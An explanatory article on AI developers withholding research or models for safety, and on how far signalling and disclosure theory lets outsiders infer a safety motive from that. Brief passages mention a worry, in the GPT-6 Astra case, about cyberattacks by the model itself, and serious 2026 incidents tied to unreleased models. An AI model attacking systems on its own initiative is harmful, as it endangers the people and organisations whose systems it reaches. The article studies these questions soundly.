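# Withholding AI research and models as a signal of safety orientation

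## What AI developers withhold and who draws conclusions from it

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes withhold a research result or a finished model from the public, citing safety. A small nonprofit made this its general rule in 2018, and by November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, had limited some of their most capable systems to users they selected. Observers disagree about whether withholding prevents harm. They also treat it as evidence about the developer, reasoning that an organisation that gives up sales or scientific credit for the sake of caution probably takes caution seriously.

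Funders, recruits, regulators and rival developers would all like to know which organisations are safety-oriented. Developers' statements help them only a little, because any company can publish a statement of concern about AI and has as much to gain from it whether or not it intends to act on it. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which explains why the company expects large risks from AI, met this objection at once. In *Anthropic*, a page of reading notes on the document, Matuschak complained that it doesn't discuss anyone's incentives, although the founders, funders and employees would all face enormous incentives to accelerate. He argued that any claim that they will resist these incentives needs its own justification.

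Withholding looks like better evidence of a safety orientation because it seems to require giving something up. How much an outsider can infer from it depends on whether the sacrifice is real and whether it would deter a developer that did not care about safety. A developer may also withhold a result because it is commercially valuable, embarrassing, or unfinished.

### Who wants to know

Donors who want to reduce the risks of AI look for organisations that share this aim so they can fund more of their work. When the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI safe, decided in 2018 to keep most of its results internal, it warned that prospective donors would find it harder to tell whether its work deserved support. Shareholders worry instead about how much revenue managers are willing to forgo. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November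 2026 after an offering that raised $81 billion, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Eleven days later, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed training its next one by six weeks. He wrote of "costly delays", which Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* mentioned alongside the pressure of Wall Street's expectations.

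Prospective employees have reason to judge a company's commitment to safety carefully, since they may spend years working there. A thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, summarizes one critic's argument that Anthropic's leaders let early investors and staff believe the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities, then later did push it. The critic concludes that potential employees should treat Anthropic much like any other company in the race. Some current employees have doubts too. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at the two companies, and some employees told her they feared executives would choose profits over safety. If employees who can watch the decisions being made are unsure about their own executives, outsiders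 who rely on press releases have little reason to be confident.

Regulators and legislators have to decide how much to leave to developers' own judgement, and developers talk to them about the systems they are withholding. OpenAI testified to the US Congress about synthetic media in 2019, while it was still withholding the largest version of its text generator GPT-2. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announces a model that only selected organisations may use, mentions ongoing discussions with US officials about the model's offensive and defensive capabilities.

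A rival developer has a more calculating interest in knowing whether a competitor will really hold back. Amodei wrote in his essay of 30 November that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*), so a rival with that knowledge could wait too without falling behind, or use the interval to overtake. There are some signs of the first, friendlier response. In the months after OpenAI held back GPT-2, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built a similar text generator, GROVER, and at first withheld its large versions. In 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their own proposal for limits on AI a few hours after Amodei's essay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). In both cases, the order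 of events is consistent with imitation but does not establish it.

Observers have reached opposite conclusions about fairly similar decisions to withhold models. Willison (2026), an independent developer with no part in the decision, took Anthropic's safety reason at face value in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Seven years earlier, the machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton had suggested that OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model was either futile or a disingenuous media strategy to create hype, as Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) report in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*.

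### What a developer can hold back, and how

Whittlestone and Ovadya break any release down into its content (what comes out), its timing, and its distribution (who receives it). Developers can release more or less of the content. They can keep an idea internal, so that outsiders do not even know which direction looked promising, or publish a paper that explains it to anyone able to follow it. Releasing code and training data makes the work much easier to reproduce. Releasing model weights, the numbers set during training, lets anyone who has them run the model on their own machines and alter it, and the developer cannot take the weights back. A developer that keeps the weights can still sell or lend access to the model. Users then send requests to the developer's computers, and the developer can monitor requests, refuse them or end access.

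A developer can also keep quiet about a model's existence or capabilities. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it aims to be thoughtful about demonstrating frontier capabilities even when it publishes nothing, presumably because a demonstration shows rivals what is possible.

Developers can release some parts of their work and withhold others. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) came with a technical paper, a much smaller model and the code for generating text from it. The company withheld the dataset, the training code and the weights of the full 1.5-billion-parameter model, but conceded that some researchers could reproduce its results. Once a method is published, withholding the weights mostly delays replication, whereas keeping the idea itself secret may delay everything others would have built on it.

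Whittlestone and Ovadya observe that few researchers or laboratories always publish systems that a reader can run, and that many leave out models, data or code needed for a straightforward replication, often for practical and commercial reasons. Withholding alone is therefore weak evidence of a developer's safety orientation. An outsider has to compare what the developer did with what it would have done without safety concerns.

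There are four main ways of withholding on grounds of safety.

- MIRI calls its research "nondisclosed-by-default": results stay internal unless there is an explicit decision to release them. Silence is the rule here and publication needs the argument.
- Delay means that a developer has a finished model and waits. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude, its main model, in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research before offering it to the public.
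- In a staged release a developer publishes a model in steps, usually from smaller to larger versions, with a review between steps. OpenAI adopted the term for GPT-2 in May 2019, when it moved from a version with 117 million parameters to one with 345 million.
- Under restricted access only vetted users may run a model, or certain functions of it, while the public cannot.

In practice, developers mix the four. OpenAI shared the larger versions of GPT-2 with partners in AI and security research while the public waited for the next stage of the release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes both a delay to the development and release of GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model, and a limit on who may use its most advanced cybersecurity functions after release. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), an early precedent for restricted access,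 proposed that the field explore risk assessment before publication and "central access licensing models".

### Capabilities research and alignment research

Developers who withhold research for safety usually mean to withhold capabilities research and share alignment research. Capabilities research makes AI systems better at tasks in general. Anthropic includes any work that makes language models more efficient or improves reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and says it generally does not publish such work because it does not want to speed up capabilities progress. Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Anthropic divides it into "alignment capabilities", new training methods for making systems more helpful, honest and harmless, and "alignment science", which examines whether those methods have worked.

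A single result can advance both safety and capabilities. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare or rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. This makes the model better at doing what its users intend, which is the aim of alignment research, but it also makes the model a better product. Anthropic acknowledges a long-running debate in the AI safety community over whether RLHF "really" was safety research, and argues that it was, because later alignment methods would not have been possible without it. That may well be right, but a capabilities researcher could defend much other work in the same way.

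MIRI faced this problem at an earlier stage, with ideas whose uses nobody could yet see, and explained it with two analogies. Interval arithmetic tracks a lower and an upper bound for every number, so a programmer knows how large the error can be, but it doesn't make computation faster. If alignment insights are like that, researchers can share them widely without speeding up the development of more powerful AI. Probability theory, by contrast, can't identify photographs of cats by itself, but it was central to discovering the machine learning methods that can. MIRI saw no reliable way to tell in advance which analogy would fit a given insight. It called alignment and capabilities work "close enough neighbors" that many alignment insights were suspect until shown to be harmless.

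A developer that publishes alignment research but withholds capabilities research must decide how to classify each result that belongs to both, and outsiders seldom see how it decides. It can publish a profitable method as safety work or keep one private by calling it hazardous. Whittlestone and Ovadya want established processes for publication decisions, partly so that laboratories cannot use the risk of misuse as an excuse for keeping advances to themselves.

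### Motive, field and competence

Here, a developer is safety-oriented if it is willing to give up revenue, speed or credit to reduce harm from AI. This is a claim about motives, which for an organisation means how its decision-makers would weigh those things against reducing harm. Safety orientation comes in degrees, since a company might accept a six-week delay but refuse a year-long one. An Anthropic spokesperson came close to this definition in telling Mills that "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", though this is itself only a statement.

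Doing alignment research is different from being safety-oriented. Methods such as RLHF make models more valuable, so a company that cared only about revenue would have reason to work on them. A developer could also be strongly safety-oriented without doing any alignment research, if its contribution was to decline to build something.

A well-meaning developer can still lack competence. It can withhold the wrong thing, or withhold the right thing and then use it carelessly in-house. Mills reports that unreleased models were behind some of the most serious incidents of 2026, including the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Anthropic spokesperson conceded, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." OpenAI wrote in 2019 that it was not sure its decision on GPT-2 was right.

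Withholding could at most be evidence of motive. It cannot show that an organisation does alignment research or does it well, and outsiders will usually know less about the quality of work that stays private. Evidence of a safety motive also does not rule out other motives. OpenAI regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical revenue stream, according to Fortune (2026), so the Astra functions it reserves for a few testers are in a field where it is seeking customers.

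### Five cases

The best-documented cases run from 2018 to 2026 and cover all four ways of withholding.

| Date | Developer | What it held back | How | Stated worry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | MIRI | Most new research results | Nondisclosed by default | Insights might advance capabilities |
| February 2019 | OpenAI | Full GPT-2 model, training code, dataset | Staged release | Deceptive or abusive text at scale |
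| Spring 2022 | Anthropic | First version of Claude | Delay | Faster progress in capabilities |
| 7 April 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview | Restricted access | Discovery and exploitation of software flaws |
| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI | Most advanced cybersecurity functions of GPT-6 Astra | Delay, then restricted access | Cyberattacks by users or by the model itself |

MIRI in 2018 and Anthropic in 2022 feared that releasing their work would speed up other developers. Nobody can observe the progress that would have followed a release. In the other three cases, the concern was that a particular model might do harm, which outsiders with access to the model can at least test.

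The five cases are also not fully independent. Amodei is an author of both the 2018 report by Brundage and colleagues and the GPT-2 announcement, and he now runs Anthropic, so four of the five involve either him or OpenAI, where he used to work. The list is also selective, since it can include only withholding that a developer chose to disclose. It is already growing, as OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and fixing security flaws, for selected customers only on 5 November 2026, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026).

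Each case raises three questions. The first is what the withholding signals, which depends on whether a developer indifferent to safety would have done the same. The second is what losses it causes, since outsiders might have found faults in the work and researchers might have built on it. MIRI expected to bear some of these losses itself, by getting less feedback and finding it harder to recruit. The third is how much of the developer's account others can check. Anyone could see that Claude was not on general sale in the summer of 2022, but it is much harder for outsiders to establish whether it was fit to sell by then and why the company waited.

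## When withholding separates safety-oriented developers from others

An outsider judging an AI developer faces much the same problem as an employer hiring a stranger. The employer wants to know how productive the applicant is, but cannot observe this before hiring and has little reason to rely on the applicant's own account. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked when an applicant's actions, such as getting an education, could still inform the employer. In signalling theory, the applicant is the sender and the hidden trait is the sender's type. An act is a costly signal of that type if it is informative because a sender without the trait would not find it worth doing.

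### Why a high price is not enough

Spence imagined two groups of job applicants who look the same to an employer but are worth 1 and 2 to it. Education doesn't make anyone more productive in his example. Reaching education level y costs the less productive applicants y in money and effort, but costs the more productive ones only y/2. The employer pays a wage of 2 to anyone who has reached some level y* and 1 to everyone else. For a less productive applicant, reaching y* adds 1 in wages and costs y*, so it isn't worthwhile if y* is above 1. A more productive applicant gets the same extra 1 at a cost of y*/2, so it is worthwhile as long as y* is below 2. When y* is between 1 and 2, only the more productive applicants reach it, so the employer can use education to separate the two groups.

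If the employer raises the bar to 3, nobody tries to reach it. The two groups then pool, meaning they make the same choice, and the employer learns nothing from it. Spence also found stable cases in which everyone gets the education and the employer still learns nothing. With equal numbers in the two groups, this can happen whenever the bar is below 0.5 and the employer assumes that anyone below it is less productive. His "critical assumption" was that education costs less for the more productive group. If education cost both groups the same and raised their wages equally, they would make the same choice, however high the cost.

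Two years later the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed a related idea to explain the peacock's tail. *Mate Selection* (Zahavi, 1975) argues that only the best males can sustain long plumes, because the plumes attract predators and make escape harder. A female that chooses a long-tailed male therefore gets one that has survived a test. Zahavi called such traits handicaps and thought the test ruled out bluffing.

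A signal does not have to be costly to be honest, although people often remember the handicap principle as saying so. Grafen (1990) built the mathematical models that persuaded most biologists of Zahavi's principle. Penn and Számadó (2019) re-examined those models in *The Handicap Principle* and found that honesty in them depends instead on the assumption that the same increase in display costs a low-quality male more than a high-quality male. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023) then derived the stable outcomes for a broad class of signalling games in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*. They found that the cost honest senders end up bearing had no effect on whether honesty was stable, and that these senders could bear no cost or even gain from sending the signal. According to *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu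 and Takács, 2022), the potential cost of cheating keeps signals honest.

People who judge a developer by what it withholds therefore need to know how much a developer indifferent to safety would have given up by doing the same, rather than how much this developer gave up. A safety-oriented company might be relieved to keep a dangerous model off the market and feel that it had sacrificed nothing. Its decision could still be good evidence that it cares about safety, provided that an indifferent company would have sold the model.

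### A model with two types of developer

Spence's reasoning can be applied to withholding using three quantities. Let c be what a developer loses by withholding, in sales, speed or credit. Let R be what it gains if outsiders believe it is safety-oriented, and suppose for now that they believe this of any developer that withholds. A safety-oriented developer also places a value v on the harm it expects to avoid by withholding, while an indifferent developer places no value on this. Each developer knows its own type, but outsiders do not.

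- A safety-oriented developer withholds if R + v is at least c.
- An indifferent developer withholds if R is at least c.

Safety-oriented developers withhold and others don't only when R < c ≤ R + v. If c is lower, both withhold, and if it is higher, neither does. The range has width v, so the more a safety-oriented developer cares about the harm, the wider the range of c over which withholding distinguishes it from others.

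Both types give up the same c in this model and differ only in what they gain from it, whereas Spence's applicants differed in what they gave up. Either difference can separate the types. *One problem, too many solutions* discusses a biological model in which young animals signal to their parents how much they need food. As here, every offspring gives up the same amount to signal, whatever its condition, and the signal can still be honest because of how the parents respond.

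The numbers in the following table are invented, and v is 50 in every row.

| Situation | c | R | Safety-oriented developer | Indifferent developer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A strong model, ready to sell | 70 | 40 | Withholds | Releases | Types separate |
| A weak model, or no computing power to serve it | 30 | 40 | Withholds | Withholds | Types pool |
| A strong model, with more praise and publicity for withholding | 70 | 80 | Withholds | Withholds | Types pool |
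| An exceptionally valuable model | 100 | 40 | Releases | Releases | Types pool |

In the second row, the indifferent developer has little to sell, so it also withholds the model to get credit for caution. In the last row, even a safety-oriented developer sells the model, because 100 is more than it is willing to give up. An outsider who sees that release therefore cannot conclude that the developer is indifferent.

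A developer also needs a way of withholding whose cost falls in the right range. Spence pointed out that if applicants could choose only one or three units of education, their choice would reveal nothing. One unit would not set the more productive group apart, and three would cost its members more than they gained. With R at 40 and v at 50, the useful range runs from just above 40 to 90. A developer that could choose only between a short delay costing 30 and cancelling the model at a cost of 100 could not separate itself, whatever its motives. Delays of adjustable length help because the developer can wait long enough to deter imitators.

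### Rewarding the signal can spoil it

The third row has the same developers as the first and differs only in that the audience admires withholding more. This greater admiration makes withholding uninformative. For example, a donor who funds every laboratory that keeps its results private will soon find it hard to tell which would have done so without the funding.

*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) treats this kind of erosion as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The standard example is the bounty that British colonial officials paid for dead cobras to reduce their numbers, which encouraged people to breed them. Similarly, an AI developer could build an alarming system, or exaggerate how alarming an ordinary one is, to withhold it publicly.

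Withholding can remain evidence of safety orientation if outsiders allow for imitation when they give credit. Suppose that half of all developers are safety-oriented, that all of these withhold, and that outsiders give credit in proportion to the chance that a withholding developer is safety-oriented. Keep c at 70 and let full credit be worth 80. If every indifferent developer also withheld, that chance would be one half and each developer would earn only 40, so some indifferent developers would stop. The equilibrium is for one in seven indifferent developers to withhold. Seven in eight of those withholding are then safety-oriented, and the credit is worth exactly 70. A safety-oriented developer is now seven times as likely to withhold as an indifferent one. This figure is called the likelihood ratio, and the further it is above 1, the stronger the evidence. If full credit is worth 105, the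 ratio falls to 2. At 140, all the indifferent developers withhold, the ratio is 1, and withholding is no evidence of safety orientation. By the same arithmetic, the weak model in the second row of the table would give a ratio of 3 instead of complete pooling.

Outsiders may still have reason to reward restraint. In the last row, neither developer withholds because R is too low, and raising it from 40 to 60 would lead only the safety-oriented developer to withhold. If the model is dangerous, even a reward large enough to make both developers withhold may be worth offering, though the audience could then no longer tell which of them would withhold without it. A regulator may accept that trade-off, but an employee deciding where to work for the next ten years probably would not.

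### How easily a developer can fake it

Some signals are hard to fake. Thomson's gazelles jump high when they see a predator, and a sluggish animal can't easily imitate the jump. Other signals can be faked, such as the bright colours of poisonous frogs, which harmless frogs copy. Rosenstock places signals on a continuum of fakeability between such cases. When a signal can be faked, a cost to sending it can keep it useful, as long as the cost is not too burdensome for honest senders. Rosenstock regards cost and fakeability as two ways of looking at the same thing, since both determine whether a sender benefits from signalling a trait it lacks.

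Withholding is easier to fake than it first appears, because a developer with nothing worth selling also has no model on sale. Letting outsiders use a withheld model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, allows them to check that it is finished and valuable. This makes the signal harder to fake than an announcement alone, even though the developer is withholding less.

Vague language makes a safety orientation easier to fake. Rosenstock observes that a dishonest seller gets away with more when the unit is a "bushel" than when it is a kilogram, because buyers cannot say exactly when the seller has cheated. Similarly, it is harder to tell whether a developer is being honest when it says "We are taking extra time for safety" than when it says that the model was ready on a particular date and will stay off the market for 90 days.

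### Four ways of paying

So far c has been a single number, but it also matters when the developer incurs it and whether the developer's later conduct can change its size. *Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts signals about AI along these lines. Its four categories come from political scientist Kai Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021). The distinctions in the middle columns of the table below come from *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026).

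| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Does the price depend on later conduct? | CSET's example for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays only if it breaks its word | Public commitments to test models |
| Sunk costs | At once | No | Investment in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Sustained verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | At once | Yes, the sender can win some of it back | Investment in more interpretable models |

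Delaying the release of a finished model best fits the definition of a sunk cost, because nothing the developer does later can recover the sales and head start it loses during the delay.

Restricted access comes closest to installment costs, because the developer has to keep vetting users and turning away other customers. The fit is loose, since a sender can't avoid true installment costs, while a developer can end these by opening access to everyone. MIRI's rule of keeping results nondisclosed by default has similar ongoing costs, in lost feedback and harder recruitment, which MIRI could also end by dropping the restriction. Restricted access usually involves some sunk costs as well. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic published a 244-page system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks, according to DGI's *The Deferral Trap* (2026), a University of Maryland analysis of AI adoption.

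A staged release can constrain a developer if it announces beforehand what each review must find before the next version comes out, because skipping a review would then be a visible breach. Without such conditions, a staged release commits the developer to little.

None of the four forms of withholding involves reducible costs, which a developer would pay up front and recover by continuing to hold back. Continuing to withhold only adds to the developer's losses, and releasing the model prevents further losses without recovering earlier ones. Patell and Guest suggest that governments put assets in escrow, to be forfeited if they break a promise of restraint and returned if they keep it. A developer could deposit money on similar terms, though this would be separate from the withholding itself.

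The differences between the mechanisms matter most when the imitator has more to gain than the honest sender. Patell and Guest study how the United States might convince other states that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They conclude that sunk and installment costs work badly for this purpose. An aggressive state gains more from being trusted than a restrained one does, because it can also exploit its advantage later, so it will accept any such cost that the restrained state would accept.

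Something similar could happen with AI developers on a smaller scale. An indifferent developer might value a reputation for safety at 100, because it plans to use the trust to win lighter regulation, while a safety-oriented developer values it at 40. Withholding would then separate the two only if c were above 100 and no more than 90, which is impossible. This seems a more serious difficulty for the theory than any shortage of gestures that require sacrifice. Outsiders should therefore also ask what a developer could do with their trust.

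Tying hands avoids part of this problem because the developer faces a penalty only if it breaks its word. But the penalty has to exceed what the developer would gain by breaking its word, and somebody has to want to impose it. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish their leaders for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the country seemed to benefit. Customers who have waited months for a model may be just as unwilling to punish a developer for releasing it earlier than promised.

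### Acts that remove the option

Patell and Guest contrast costly signals with what they call foreclosure guarantees, acts that make a later choice difficult or impossible. For example, a government might ensure that its AI systems lack certain dangerous capabilities, or refuse to use them even when their operators ask. If other states could confirm this, they would no longer need to guess the government's intentions.

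A developer that withholds a model can still publish its weights or sell it later, and this flexibility is probably part of the appeal. Deleting the weights would be a stronger commitment, but the developer could train a similar model again, and outsiders could hardly rule out a spare copy. Publishing the weights is irreversible, so a developer can permanently commit to releasing a model much more convincingly than it can commit to withholding one.

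Verification is difficult for governments too. Patell and Guest point out that an adversary would have to confirm both that the AI systems it knew about were safe and that no others existed. The second task might require tracking large amounts of computing power to rule out secret data centres. A guarantee would also have to cover successor systems and any inventions made with the AI that were themselves dangerous. Limits this broad could block useful research as well as harmful uses.

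Even a perfect guarantee against release would, once in place, reveal little about whether a developer is safety-oriented, because an indifferent developer would be equally unable to release the model. This would not matter to someone worried only about the harm. A prospective employee or donor would learn more from the developer's decision to bind itself, and would again need to ask whether an indifferent developer would have found that decision worth what it gave up.

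### Where the model is too simple

The model has only two types of developer, although concern for safety comes in degrees. If developers vary in that concern, withholding shows only that v is at least c minus R. In the first row of the earlier table, that minimum is 30, and the developer's v may be no higher. The model also assumes that indifferent developers have no reason of their own to avoid harm. If releasing the AI model would cost any developer 35 in lawsuits and lost customers, the indifferent developer in the first row would also withhold, because 40 + 35 is more than 70.

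Another complication is that v combines how much a developer cares with how much harm it expects. A company that cares a lot will still release a model it believes is harmless, while a moderately concerned company that exaggerates the danger will withhold its model. Spence also noted that the cost of a signal may vary with one trait and not with another. A developer with plenty of income from other products can wait more easily than one that is short of money, so a long delay might separate rich developers from poor ones and reveal little about their motives.

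Outsiders rarely know c. Suppose they give full credit worth 40, as in the first version of the model, and think c is equally likely to be 30 or 70. A safety-oriented developer would withhold at either value and an indifferent one only at 30, so withholding has a likelihood ratio of 2. Within the model, withholding would be conclusive evidence of safety orientation if outsiders learned that c was 70, and no evidence if they learned that it was 30. Information about the developer's order book or spare computing capacity can therefore matter more than further detail about its concerns. Obtaining this information is also a problem, because, as CSET notes, the transparency a signal needs can conflict with privacy and security.

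A single R also hides disagreements between audiences. Recruits and regulators might together reward a delay with 60 while investors punish it with a loss of 20, for the net 40 used above. Rosenstock notes that the same public signal can mean different things to different receivers. For example, investors may know that a delayed model was losing money and see the delay as good management, while the public sees it as a sacrifice. Spence also assumed that senders enter the market too rarely to build a reputation, which fits a job applicant better than a developer that makes such decisions every few months.

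Finally, the people who make an organisation's decisions may have different aims. Rosenstock observes that the people who write a company's ethical principles may be honest about their intentions, and the document can still be useless as a guide to what the company will do. The same doubt applies to decisions to withhold. A head of research might vote to delay a model because of its risks, and a head of sales because the data centres are full, but outsiders would see one delay with one official reason. An organisation's aims can also change. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem, in which a signal that would be credible from a sender with fixed aims may fail if the personnel change, or if the same people change their aims as they gain power. A withheld model is therefore evidence about the people who prevailed in that decision, but outsiders have to find out separately whether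 those people are still in charge.

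## What silence tells an outsider

Under signalling theory, a developer can earn credit by withholding research or models. But under the theory of voluntary disclosure, which economists developed a few years after Spence's work on signalling, buyers should suspect that a seller's goods are poor if the seller could prove at no cost that they are excellent and doesn't. By the same reasoning, an AI laboratory's unpublished results are probably its weak ones.

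### Why silence unravels

Suppose each laboratory has one result, whose quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The laboratory knows the quality, can prove it by publishing with no downside, and wants as much credit as possible. Outsiders give credit equal to the quality they expect. If every laboratory stayed silent, outsiders would credit each with 50, so any laboratory with a result above 50 would do better to publish. Only laboratories with results between 0 and 50 would then stay silent, and outsiders would credit them with 25. Laboratories with results between 25 and 50 would then publish too, lowering the credit for silence to 12.5. This continues until only a laboratory with a worthless result has no reason to publish. Economists call this process unravelling. Outsiders come to treat silence as bad news because every laboratory with good news discloses it.

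Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, reaches the same conclusion using boxes of apples. Each box holds between 0 and 100 apples, and the seller may leave the label blank but may not lie. A buyer who sees a blank label can conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have written "at least three". By the same logic, "at least six" means exactly six. The seller discloses everything even though it is a monopolist whose customers will never return, the case in which a seller has most reason to mislead.

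Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman who can conceal data about a product but can't misreport it. Buyers with accurate expectations are right on average, so if they overrate one seller who conceals something, they must underrate another. The underrated seller would do better to reveal everything, and buyers would then stop overrating the one who still conceals. In a second version, the buyer has time for only some of the data. The salesman then reports the most favourable items, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst item reported. A reader of a laboratory's publication list could similarly guess that its unpublished projects are no better than the weakest paper on the list.

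These arguments hold only if disclosure is free and easy to check, and outsiders know that the sender has something to disclose. Grossman notes that a doctor can easily prove which medical school he attended, but not that he is the best ulcer doctor in the world. Milgrom's buyer can even verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", but no outsider can verify that statement from an AI laboratory.

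The arguments also hold only if outsiders reason this carefully. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple disclosure game. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, roughly as the theory predicts. But without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders withheld. People who follow AI developers seldom get such feedback because they rarely learn what a laboratory withheld, so they may well interpret silence too favourably.

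### What stops the unravelling

Disclosure often has a downside for a laboratory. Suppose a laboratory loses the equivalent of 10 units of credit when it publishes, perhaps because rivals learn from the paper. Publishing a result worth 20 then brings a net gain of 10. If every laboratory with a result below 20 stays silent, silence also brings 10, so 20 is the cut-off at which a laboratory is indifferent between publishing and staying silent. If the loss is 30, the cut-off rises to 60, and if the loss is 50 or more, nobody publishes.

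Robert Verrecchia built the standard model of this kind in 1983. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) summarizes its result: the level of quality above which a firm discloses rises with the cost of disclosing. Verrecchia later found that this level falls when the information is more precise, because withholding it then harms the firm more. A laboratory could therefore withhold a vague early idea with less harm to itself than a clear test score.

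A sender may also have nothing to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as an earnings forecast, whose release would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. Economists now associate the paper with the explanation that investors can't tell whether a silent manager has any information.

Suppose 25 of 100 laboratories have nothing to report because they have not finished their evaluations. Outsiders would credit these 25 with an average of 50 if they could identify them. The other 75 have results spread evenly from 0 to 100, and publishing is again free. In equilibrium, laboratories with results below about 33 stay silent. There are 25 of these, with an average of about 17, so the silent group as a whole averages 33 and no laboratory would gain by switching. Silence is still bad news, but much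 milder than in Grossman's example, and the laboratories with poor results benefit from resembling those with none. They would benefit less if fewer laboratories had nothing to report. If only one in nine had nothing to report, the cut-off would fall to 25.

Some senders stay silent because they expect other evidence to show their quality. *Too cool for school?* (Feltovich, Harbaugh and To, 2002) calls this countersignalling. In its example, job applicants are worth 400, 700 or 900 to an employer, and there are as many at 400 as at 900. Both better groups have good school grades that they could mention for free, while the weakest applicants would have to lie to claim good grades. The employer will also hear from each applicant's former boss, who always praises the best applicants, never praises the weakest, and praises the middle group half the time.

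Suppose the employer believes that only the middle group mentions grades. A middling applicant gets 700 by mentioning them, but would average only 650 by keeping quiet, with an even chance of passing for the best or the weakest. A top applicant gets 700 by mentioning grades and 900 by keeping quiet, because the boss's praise rules out the weakest group. The weakest keep quiet too, provided that lying would cost them at least 300. The best and weakest applicants therefore both keep quiet, and the employer relies on the reference to tell them apart. Even if the boss is wrong about the best and the weakest a quarter of the time, a top applicant still does slightly better by keeping quiet, expecting 712.5 rather than 700.

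Feltovich and colleagues also tested the idea experimentally with two games, one with extra information of this kind and one without it. Play began almost identically in both, but as it went on, high-quality senders often stayed silent in the game with the extra information and almost never did in the other.

### Which explanation fits AI research

For unpublished research, the main explanation is probably that outsiders don't know whether there is anything to disclose. They usually can't tell whether a laboratory has tried an idea, let alone whether it worked. This explanation is weaker for a finished model that outside testers have used.

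Disclosure also has drawbacks in AI, and they may be greatest for the most important results. Verrecchia, Kim and Taylor (2020), in *Voluntary Disclosure when Private Information and Proprietary Costs are Jointly Determined*, point out that models of disclosure traditionally treat the size of the information gap and the cost of closing it as independent. They study a setting in which a larger gap also means a higher cost. A powerful new training method seems to fit this setting, because the more it would impress outsiders, the more it would help rivals or people who might misuse it.

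In the earlier example of evenly spread results that cost nothing to publish, suppose that all those above 80 are too dangerous to release. Their average quality is 90, so outsiders must allow for the possibility that a silent laboratory has something remarkable. Laboratories with results below about 43 take advantage of this by staying silent too. Of every 63 silent laboratories, about 20 have a dangerous result and 43 have a mediocre one that they could safely have published. An outsider who took every silence as failure would be wrong about the 20, but outsiders who allow for dangerous results give most silent laboratories more credit than their results deserve.

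Countersignalling probably fits only a few developers. A company with widely used models doesn't need another paper to prove that it can do research, but a new laboratory may. However, the company's record is mostly evidence of competence. Silence could countersignal a safety orientation only if outsiders had some independent evidence of motive, however noisy, and less trusted developers found silence too risky to copy. Outsiders rarely have that evidence, so they should be wary of treating a developer's silence about safety as a sign of confidence.

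### Four causes of silence

A laboratory may say nothing about a project because the result is dangerous and it wants to prevent harm. It may also have no result to report, because the idea failed or the work isn't finished. The result may be a trade secret that would help competitors, or it may be unwelcome, such as a test showing that a product is less safe than customers believe. Companies in several industries have kept findings quiet for the last two reasons.

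Suppose that an outsider could somehow learn why 100 projects were silent, and found the following. The counts are invented.

| Cause of silence | Projects | Chance, given silence alone | Chance, given proof that a result exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous result | 10 | 10% | 17% |
| No result | 40 | 40% | 0% |
| Trade secret | 35 | 35% | 58% |
| Unwelcome result | 15 | 15% | 25% |

An outsider who sees only silence should put the chance of a dangerous result at 10%. Proof that a result exists rules out the 40 projects without one, leaving 10 dangerous results among the remaining 60 projects, or about 17%. Such proof is available for every dangerous result but for only 50 of the 90 other projects, so the likelihood ratio is 1.8 in favor of a dangerous result.

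That is a modest gain for verification that might be difficult. The laboratory has shown that it has a result, but commercial secrecy is still more than three times as likely as danger to be the reason for withholding it. Evidence that the result has no commercial value would help more, because it would also rule out the 35 trade secrets and raise the chance of a dangerous result to 10 in 25, or 40%.

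Some projects, such as a method for training models more cheaply, could be both dangerous and profitable to keep secret. An outsider judging the laboratory's motives should count such a project as a dangerous result only if the laboratory would have published it had it been safe.

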